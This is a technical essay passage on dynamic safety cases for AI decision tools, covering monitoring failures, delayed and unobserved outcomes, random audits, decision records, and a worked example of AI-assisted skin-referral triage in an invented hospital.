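A monitor may also show no breaches because it is broken. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information, wrong thresholds, service interruptions and too many alerts among the causes of monitoring failure. Solozobov's framework therefore has a separate status for impaired monitoring. If the log stops recording acceptance times, the ward's display should show "no data" instead of a green light.

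### Assurance cases that respond to operational data

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting the safety case to data from operation. Habli's slides based on that paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describe a cycle in which engineers identify the main uncertainties in the case, monitor measurable signs of them, analyse what the data mean for confidence in each claim, and respond. Software can carry out some responses by rule. One rule removes the parts of the argument that depend on an assumed air traffic density if traffic becomes denser than that. Another gives an engineer an urgent task when confidence in a claim falls too far.

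Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) later made the connection more concrete in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* by colouring each claim green, orange or red as data arrive. When a claim needs several sub-claims, their rules make it green only if all of the sub-claims are green. A strict version makes it red if any sub-claim is red. Orange would be more accurate for most arguments, because a false sub-claim usually leaves the claim it supports unresolved.

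*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses practical drift, the danger that people relax safeguards to get more work done and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. Their worked example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to taxi along a runway. If the aircraft strays from the centreline, a backup function should disengage the network. This worked in 24 of 32 flight tests.

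Suppose operators then delay the disengagement to keep traffic moving, so that it fails by the original standard in four of ten taxi operations. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises 49%, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the official risk category doesn't change. If the operators also delay the emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, 15 times the approved level, and there may still have been no accident.

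Denney and Pai therefore track the ratio of current to approved risk as well as the category. They also keep the metric unchanged when operators relax a safeguard. If nurses on Ward 6 begin using blood-sugar readings up to two hours old, the ward should still count every suggestion based on a reading older than the original one-hour limit.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, let indicators change the confidence in a claim directly. They tested this on simulated software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The initial confidence comes from testing, where the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Periods without a violation then raise confidence gradually, while a violation lowers it at once. This is deliberately harsher than a standard statistical update, in which a few violations would hardly matter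 after thousands of good results. But confidence also rises whenever the monitor finds nothing, which is safe only if the monitor can detect the failures. The researchers knew where every cone was in the simulation, but a hospital or an employer rarely has such complete information.

Applications are appearing in several fields. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, apply dynamic safety cases to collaborative robots, which work close to people. They use the standards for these robots to structure the case and look for indicators that engineers can extract from it and measure during operation. They consider safety features such as limits on force and speed, and propose adding a digital twin to reduce uncertainty. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes ACR Assess-AI, a system that supports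 monitoring of medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) looks for ways to combine current evidence into one decision about a claim before new code goes ahead, with a separate result when no decision is defensible.

Buysse and colleagues say practical applications are still scarce. According to Lee and colleagues, this is partly because operational data can overwhelm the people who maintain the case, updating an argument automatically is complex, and there are no common standards for handling the evidence. Ward 6 could sensibly start by letting software mark a claim as unresolved and having a person make any change to the argument.

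### Outcomes that arrive months later

A dangerous insulin dose usually shows its effect within hours, but many other decisions take much longer to judge. The employer in the earlier example, whose model predicts whether applicants will stay for a year, has to wait a year to learn whether a forecast was right. Solozobov calls this wait the blind period.

Organizations often monitor substitutes for outcomes in the meantime, such as changes in the applicants' characteristics or in the model's scores. Solozobov tested three kinds of substitute on 590,540 online transactions after introducing artificial changes. Together they detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that left the inputs looking the same and altered only their relationship to fraud. Monitoring without outcomes cannot reliably detect this second kind of change. For example, if a competitor near the warehouse raises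 its pay, the same sort of applicant may now leave sooner, but the application forms will not show it.

The simplest remedy is to calculate error rates only for decisions whose outcomes are complete. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, follows this rule because a low error measured against incomplete sales figures can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the employer hires 200 people in January, all of whom the model predicts will stay, and ten have left by April. Reporting an error rate of 5% would be wrong, because more will leave.

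The employer can still use the early departures to estimate the full-year rate. If a quarter of those who left within a year in the past had left by April, ten departures by then suggest about 40 by the end of the year, or 20%. The estimate will be wrong if people begin to leave earlier or later than before.

Another approach, from *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026), uses the model's own probabilities to count each pending case until its outcome arrives. In some real datasets, this recovered the correct figure for the share of true cases that the model found, but it only partly corrected other measures, such as the share of its alarms that were right. The method depends on the model's probabilities being accurate, so it is least reliable when the model has started to go wrong.

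The best check is to find out the correct answer early for a random sample of cases. A bank could investigate 200 recent transactions instead of waiting for customers to complain. The employer can't learn in April who will still be there in December, but it could ask 50 recent recruits whether they plan to leave. It should also allow for the delay when it sets expiry dates for its evidence, since the complete results available in January 2028 will be for people it hired in January 2027.

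### Outcomes nobody sees

The employer will never learn whether rejected applicants would have stayed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in lending, school admissions and bail, where a judge can observe reoffending before trial only among released defendants.

A poor model can seem excellent when it is judged only on the cases it accepts. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, the model accepts only one kind of case, and every case of that kind turns out well. Retraining on those results pushes the model towards the most extreme version of its rule, because the data include no cases that could correct it.

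A random audit can supply the missing outcomes. Suppose the employer claims that at most 20% of the people it rejects would have stayed for a year. Out of 700 applicants the model would reject, the employer picks 35 at random and hires them anyway. If 14 of them stay, the estimate is 40%, or about 280 of the 700. The 95% interval runs from roughly 24% to 58%, which is entirely above 20% and so refutes the claim. The selection has to be random. If managers chose the 35 most promising applicants, the employer could infer little about the other 665.

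This audit means the employer will hire some unsuitable people, but it would be unacceptable to release dangerous defendants at random or to give patients doses that a safeguard had blocked. For such decisions, independent experts can review a random sample of refusals without seeing the model's output. Their reviews provide a second opinion rather than an outcome, so the assurance case needs a sideclaim that their judgements are sound.

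### Corrections that hide the model's errors

On Ward 6, the rate of dangerous doses depends on the nurses as well as the model. The model makes a dangerous suggestion in one case in 500 and nurses miss a quarter of these, so 0.5 dangerous doses in 1,000 entries come from missed suggestions. Suppose the model starts making dangerous suggestions twice as often, but the nurses notice something odd and now miss only an eighth. The rate is still 0.5 in 1,000, so an indicator that counts only entered doses wouldn't change, although the claim about the model's accuracy is now false. If the nurses then tire and miss a quarter again, the rate doubles to 1 in 1,000. Errors after safe suggestions bring the total to 1.25 in 1,000, which is over the limit.

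The hospital therefore has to keep the model's original suggestion as well as the final dose. How often nurses override the model is a warning sign that is easy to track, but an override may be the nurse's mistake rather than the model's. Solozobov adds that such signals can take days or weeks to appear and may reflect new staff or a new policy.

The remedy is again a random audit, in which specialists could judge 150 randomly chosen suggestions each month without seeing what the nurse entered. If the model's error rate rose to one in 50, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But a month with no errors found would only support an upper limit of about one in 50 on the error rate, so the audit can't replace the full accuracy review. The specialists should also look at the overridden suggestions, where errors are more likely, but leave these extra cases out of the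 estimated rate.

People can also change the outcome the model predicted. If a manager gives a pay rise to someone predicted to leave, and the person stays, the forecast looks wrong even though the person might have left without the rise. The employer could record such actions and, for a random group of staff, hide the forecast from managers until the year is over.

### The records each decision must leave

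These checks work only if the organization can reconstruct the decision. Two proposals from September 2026 set out what to record. They concern AI agents, but their distinctions also apply to a nurse who uses AI.

Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, separates four kinds of record that a single log entry might blur together. If the hospital sent approved doses to an electronic pump, they might look like this:

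| Record | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The nurse approves 14 units | Whether the pump received the instruction |
| Control | The pump confirms receipt | Whether it delivered the dose |
| Execution | The pump reports delivering 14 units | Whether the patient's blood sugar fell |
| Effect | The laboratory reports a lower blood sugar | Whether 14 units was the right dose |

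AIREP compares the authorized action with the one carried out, so if 14 units were authorized and the pump reported 41, that would count as a failure. If the pump's report is absent, the result is "missing", which is neither a pass nor proof that the pump did nothing.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists the minimum contents of a record: an identifier, the type of event, who acted, the policy and its version, the time, a link to the previous record, a digital fingerprint of the relevant file, and signatures. Ward 6's log should already contain the model version, suggestion and dose. It would also need the outcome and the date the outcome became final. If the ward selects a case for audit, it should record the chance of selection, which is needed to scale up the result correctly.

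Both proposals state the limits of such records. A valid signature shows that someone with the right key signed a record, but the record could still be false. A recorded approval doesn't show that the nurse understood the dose, which is why the ward still needs seeded-error tests. A fingerprint can reveal later changes to a file, but it doesn't keep the contents secret. Abak warns that an outsider may be able to guess simple contents and check each guess against the fingerprint. This could expose an insulin dose, since only a few dozen doses are plausible.

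There is little evidence for the proposals themselves. Abak's software passed its release tests, and a trial mapping to another company's agent software used 11 synthetic scenarios, but AIREP remains experimental. Brömme's model is purely conceptual.

A log also can't show that it is complete. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as the number of expected events with a valid record, divided by the number expected. The expected number must come from a source other than the log, because otherwise coverage would always be 100%. If a ward's medication charts show 1,800 insulin doses and the log contains records for 1,746 of them, coverage is 97%. The 54 unrecorded doses may include those that nurses entered while the software was failing, so the ward should investigate them before it relies on an error rate calculated from the rest.

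## A complete example: triage of hospital referrals

The hospital, the tool and their figures are made up, but the studies cited are real. GPs send the hospital about 600 skin referrals a month, each with a letter and photographs. An AI tool suggests "urgent" or "routine", and a nurse decides. Urgent patients see a dermatologist within two weeks. Routine patients may wait months, during which a melanoma could spread.

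For seven days after the nurse's decision, a dermatologist can look again at any referral that the GP sent as urgent but the nurse marked routine. After that the mark is final. The hospital makes this claim:

> From 1 March to 31 August, when nurses at this hospital use version 1 of the tool, at most 2% of urgent referrals end up marked routine.

A referral counts as urgent if two dermatologists, working separately and without seeing the tool's suggestion, both judge it urgent. A third settles disagreements. About half of the referrals are urgent, which is realistic. *Primary Care Skin Lesion Referrals Assessed via Teledermatology* (Hamid, Vandormael and colleagues, 2025) reports 194 urgent referrals among 383. The hospital can therefore expect 1,800 urgent referrals in six months, and the claim allows 36 of them to be missed.

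Missed cancers would be a more direct measure of harm, but there are too few cancers to estimate the miss rate precisely. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance for the health service in England, reports that about 6% of urgent skin referrals are cancer. At that rate, 600 urgent referrals would include 36 cancers. Even if the nurses missed none of them, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate would be 8%. To lower the bound to 2%, they would have to miss none of 149 cancers, which would take about eight months of referrals.

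### The tree

| Branch | Sub-claim | Sideclaim | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | At most 2% of urgent referrals in a realistic test are finally marked routine | The test letters resemble those that will arrive from March | The dermatologists wrongly called some urgent letters routine, which hid misses |
| Nurses' use of advice | Nurses catch at least 70% of wrong "routine" suggestions | The planted errors are as hard to spot as the tool's own | Nurses took more care because they knew it was a test |
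| Detection and correction | The seven-day check corrects at least a third of the nurses' misses | The check takes place every week, including holidays | The dermatologist sees the tool's suggestion and repeats its mistake |

The first branch measures the whole process once, in February. The other two give reasons to expect a similar result in later months, when the tool may make more mistakes than it did in the test.

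The hospital chose the limits of 70% and one third after running the tool on older letters without showing anyone its suggestions. The tool wrongly suggested "routine" for about one urgent referral in 12, or 50 in 600. If nurses caught only 70% of those, 15 would remain. If the dermatologist's check then corrected only a third of the 15, ten would remain, or 1.7% of the 600. The process would therefore stay within 2% even if the nurses and the dermatologist only just met their limits.

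The hospital then deals with the defeaters. Two dermatologists judge each letter, which makes the mistakes described in the first less likely. NICE's committee had a similar concern about a study of a real tool, in which a single dermatologist had supplied the diagnosis for every lesion without a biopsy. The hospital removes the third defeater by hiding the tool's suggestion during the seven-day check. It can't remove the second before nurses start using the tool, so it accepts this as a residual doubt and plans to compare the time nurses spend on each referral in March with the time they spent in the test.

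### Testing the three sub-claims

In February the hospital's audit department gives the nurses 1,200 letters from December and January, of which 600 are urgent. At three minutes a letter, they take 60 hours of nursing time. The tool wrongly suggests "routine" for 50 of the urgent letters. Nurses catch 40 of these errors, and the seven-day check corrects another five, so five urgent referrals end up marked routine.

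The observed rate is 5/600, or 0.83%. *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for physicists, includes a table that gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 10.51 for a count of five. Dividing by 600 gives an upper bound of about 1.75%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 1.74%. Both bounds are below 2%, so the first sub-claim is supported.

The process would also have passed with six misses, which give a bound of 1.97%, but not with seven, which give 2.19%. Even a process with a true miss rate of 1% for urgent referrals, half the limit, would fail the test about 39% of the time.

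Nurses could also pass by marking every referral urgent, so the hospital separately claims that they mark at least 75% of routine referrals correctly. They mark 480 of the 600 routine letters correctly, which is 80%, with a lower bound of 77%.

In the same test, nurses caught 40 of the tool's 50 errors, or 80%. But the one-sided lower bound for 40 out of 50 is only about 68%, which leaves the second sub-claim unresolved. The audit department therefore runs a seeded-error test with 120 wrong "routine" suggestions. Nurses catch 96, again 80%, but the larger sample raises the lower bound to about 73%, which supports the second sub-claim.

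To test the third sub-claim, the department plants 60 misses among the nurses' decisions. The process corrects 30 of them, which puts the lower bound on the correction rate at about 39%, above the required one-third. Most of the other 30 never reached the dermatologist because the GP hadn't sent them as urgent.

### Confidence and the review date

The safety committee now judges how confident it is in each sub-claim, allowing for doubts about the sideclaims. It settles on 95% for the sub-claim about final decisions and 90% for each of the other two. The 95% is a judgement, unrelated to the level of the bound.

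The case holds only if all three sub-claims are true. If the committee doesn't know how the sub-claims depend on each other, it adds the doubts (5% + 10% + 10% = 25%), which leaves at least 75% confidence. If they are independent, it multiplies the confidences (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90), which gives about 77%. The results are so close that the committee uses 75% without settling whether the sub-claims are independent.

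To see whether 75% is enough, the committee guesses that 4% of urgent referrals would be missed if the case were wrong. The expected rate is then 0.75 × 0.83% + 0.25 × 4%, or about 1.6%. That is within the limit, but a guess of 6% would have raised the expected rate to 2.1%.

The first test left 2.00 − 1.75 = 0.25 percentage points of headroom. The clinicians assume that the rate of misses could rise by 0.05 points a month, so the evidence lasts five months, until 31 July. The seeded-error test has three points of headroom. If the share of errors that nurses catch could fall by half a point a month, that evidence lasts six months. The medical director authorizes version 1 until the earlier date, 31 July. The claim runs a month past that date, so the hospital sets a review for 15 June, which leaves six weeks to repeat the test.

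Five months is also within Srivastava's 180-day default, but that default depends on fast detection, and the seven-day check found only half of the planted misses. If the committee considers this slow detection, the 90-day default applies and the authorization ends on 30 May.

In May 2025, NICE gave a real tool of this kind much longer. It allowed the health service to use DERM, which assesses photographs of skin lesions, for three years while its maker, Skin Analytics, gathers more evidence. The company must report to NICE every year, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't provide the evidence. NICE last reviewed the recommendations in March 2026 and left them unchanged. Three years suits a national decision about whether the technology is worth having, but a hospital also needs to check more often that its own process still works.

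### The supplier updates the model

On 10 May, in the third month, the supplier releases version 2 and announces that it will switch off version 1 on 7 June. The February results are still true, but only of version 1, like the outdated form check in Alglave and Cousot's passport example. The hospital treats the new version as a major change and looks up each piece of evidence in its register:

| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Effect | What the hospital does |
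|---|---|---|---|
| Test of final decisions | Critical | Invalid for version 2 | Repeats it |
| Seeded-error test | Relevant | Retest | Repeats it with errors that version 2 makes |
| Test of the seven-day check | Peripheral | Review | Confirms that the screen still hides the suggestion, and keeps the result |

Nurses can continue to use version 1 until 7 June, because the evidence for it still stands.

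A real update shows why the hospital can't rely on the supplier's word that a new version is better. DERM changed versions in April 2022 while two English hospital trusts were using it. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for each version separately. In Birmingham, the old version labelled 96.0% of cancers as cancer and the new one 98.9%. The share of harmless lesions that DERM cleared also rose, from 49.4% to 73.4%. But DERM flagged a smaller share of all the lesions that needed referral, including precancerous ones, down from 93.4% to 87.4%. The two versions assessed different patients, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a hospital whose claim was about cancers could have welcomed the update, but if its claim covered all lesions needing referral, it would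 have had reason to stop and investigate.

For its own retest, the hospital uses 1,200 letters from March and April, again including 600 urgent ones, and gives each nurse letters that a colleague originally handled. This time eight urgent referrals end up marked routine. The observed rate of 1.33% is still below the limit, but the upper bound of 14.43/600, or about 2.4%, is above it. The lower bound is 3.98/600, or about 0.7%, so the result doesn't refute the claim either, and the claim is unresolved for version 2.

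Eight misses instead of five could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally good, version 2 would have at least eight of the 13 misses about 29% of the time. The earlier steps are more informative:

| | Version 1, February | Version 2, May |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters in the test | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong "routine" suggestions | 50 | 80 |
| Errors nurses caught | 40 | 64 |
| Misses the check corrected | 5 | 8 |
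| Final misses | 5 | 8 |

Nurses still caught 80% of the errors and the check still corrected half of the rest, but the tool made many more mistakes. The hospital's log shows that version 1 had made only 52 wrong suggestions on the same 600 letters, so the new letters did not cause the increase. The supplier therefore needs to fix the model, and retraining the nurses would be the wrong response.

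In the repeated seeded-error test, nurses catch 98 of 120 errors, with a lower bound of about 75%, which again supports the second sub-claim. But its 70% limit is no longer strict enough. With 80 wrong suggestions, nurses who caught 70% would miss 24, and a check that corrected a third of those would leave 16, or 2.7% of the 600. The second and third sub-claims can therefore both be true for version 2 while the process misses too many urgent referrals. If someone kept the old confidence figures, the case would still show 75% confidence.

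### Double reading and renewal

A late melanoma diagnosis can be fatal, so R-BED's rules allow the hospital only restricted use of version 2, with a tested safeguard outside the model. The hospital proposes double reading, in which a dermatologist who hasn't seen the tool's suggestion reads every referral that a nurse wants to mark routine.

The hospital can't assume that double reading will work. If a dermatologist missed one urgent referral in ten, independently of the nurses' mistakes, double reading would leave about one of the eight misses, but if the same unusual photographs misled both the nurses and the dermatologist, it could leave all eight. The audit department therefore mixes the eight letters with 200 routine ones and gives them to a dermatologist who hasn't seen them before. The dermatologist marks six of the eight urgent. Two misses in 600 give an upper bound of 6.30/600, or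 1.05%, so double reading meets the 2% limit. From 7 June, nurses may use version 2 only with double reading.

Evidence from real clinics also suggests that a second reader helps. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports that dermatologists reviewed 311 of DERM's assessments and found four cancers that it had classified as benign. NICE's committee considered an estimate that such a review could raise the share of cancers detected from 95% to about 98%.

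But the benefit of a second reading depends on the version of the AI. Thomas and colleagues report that second readers in Birmingham overruled 502 of the earlier version's 1,393 recommendations to discharge a patient, and 11 of those 502 patients had skin cancer. With the later version, they overruled 588 of 1,486, which created a lot of work for hospital dermatologists but found no skin cancers. In the invented hospital, double reading gives a dermatologist about 250 extra referrals a month, which take roughly eight hours at two minutes each.

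The hospital could try to end double reading with a larger test. If version 2 continued to miss 1.33% of urgent referrals, a test of 1,300 urgent letters would find about 17 misses and give an upper bound of 1.96%. All 1,300 letters would have to be new, because adding 700 to the existing 600 after a disappointing result would make the bound unreliable. Collecting them would take more than four months.

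The original claim ends on 31 August. For renewal, the hospital writes a new claim about version 2 with double reading, because the dermatologist is now part of the configured system. The bound of 1.05% leaves 0.95 points of headroom, which would last 19 months at the assumed rise of 0.05 points a month. The 180-day maximum is shorter, so a new authorization from 1 September could run until 28 February at the latest. If the supplier releases a repaired version before then, the hospital has to test it in the same way before dropping double reading.

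### Two mistakes a reviewer should catch

Every calculation above could be right and the case could still be wrong about the letters in the first test.

Suppose GPs switched to a new referral form on 1 February. The test report is dated 20 February, but all the letters in it are from December and January. The old letters described each lesion in the GP's own words, while the new form has boxes to tick. If the tool learned to look for phrases such as "growing quickly", it may do worse without them. The sideclaim that the test letters resemble future ones would be false, and the first sub-claim would be unresolved from the start. A reviewer should ask for the dates of both the letters and the report. Waiting until the end of February would have provided about 300 urgent letters on the new form, enough to support the claim only if the nurses missed no more than one.

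The other mistake is to take the 600 urgent letters from the urgent clinic's appointment list, which is convenient but includes only patients whom someone has already recognized as urgent. It omits patients whom earlier staff wrongly marked routine, and their letters are probably the hardest to classify. Thomas and colleagues note that doctors find about a quarter of melanomas in routine referrals or follow-up appointments.

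Suppose 12 of every 600 urgent referrals had gone to the routine clinic by mistake, and nurses using the tool would have missed six of those 12. A sample from all referrals would then have contained about 11 misses instead of five. The upper bound would have been about 3%, and the director would have had no grounds to authorize version 1 in March.
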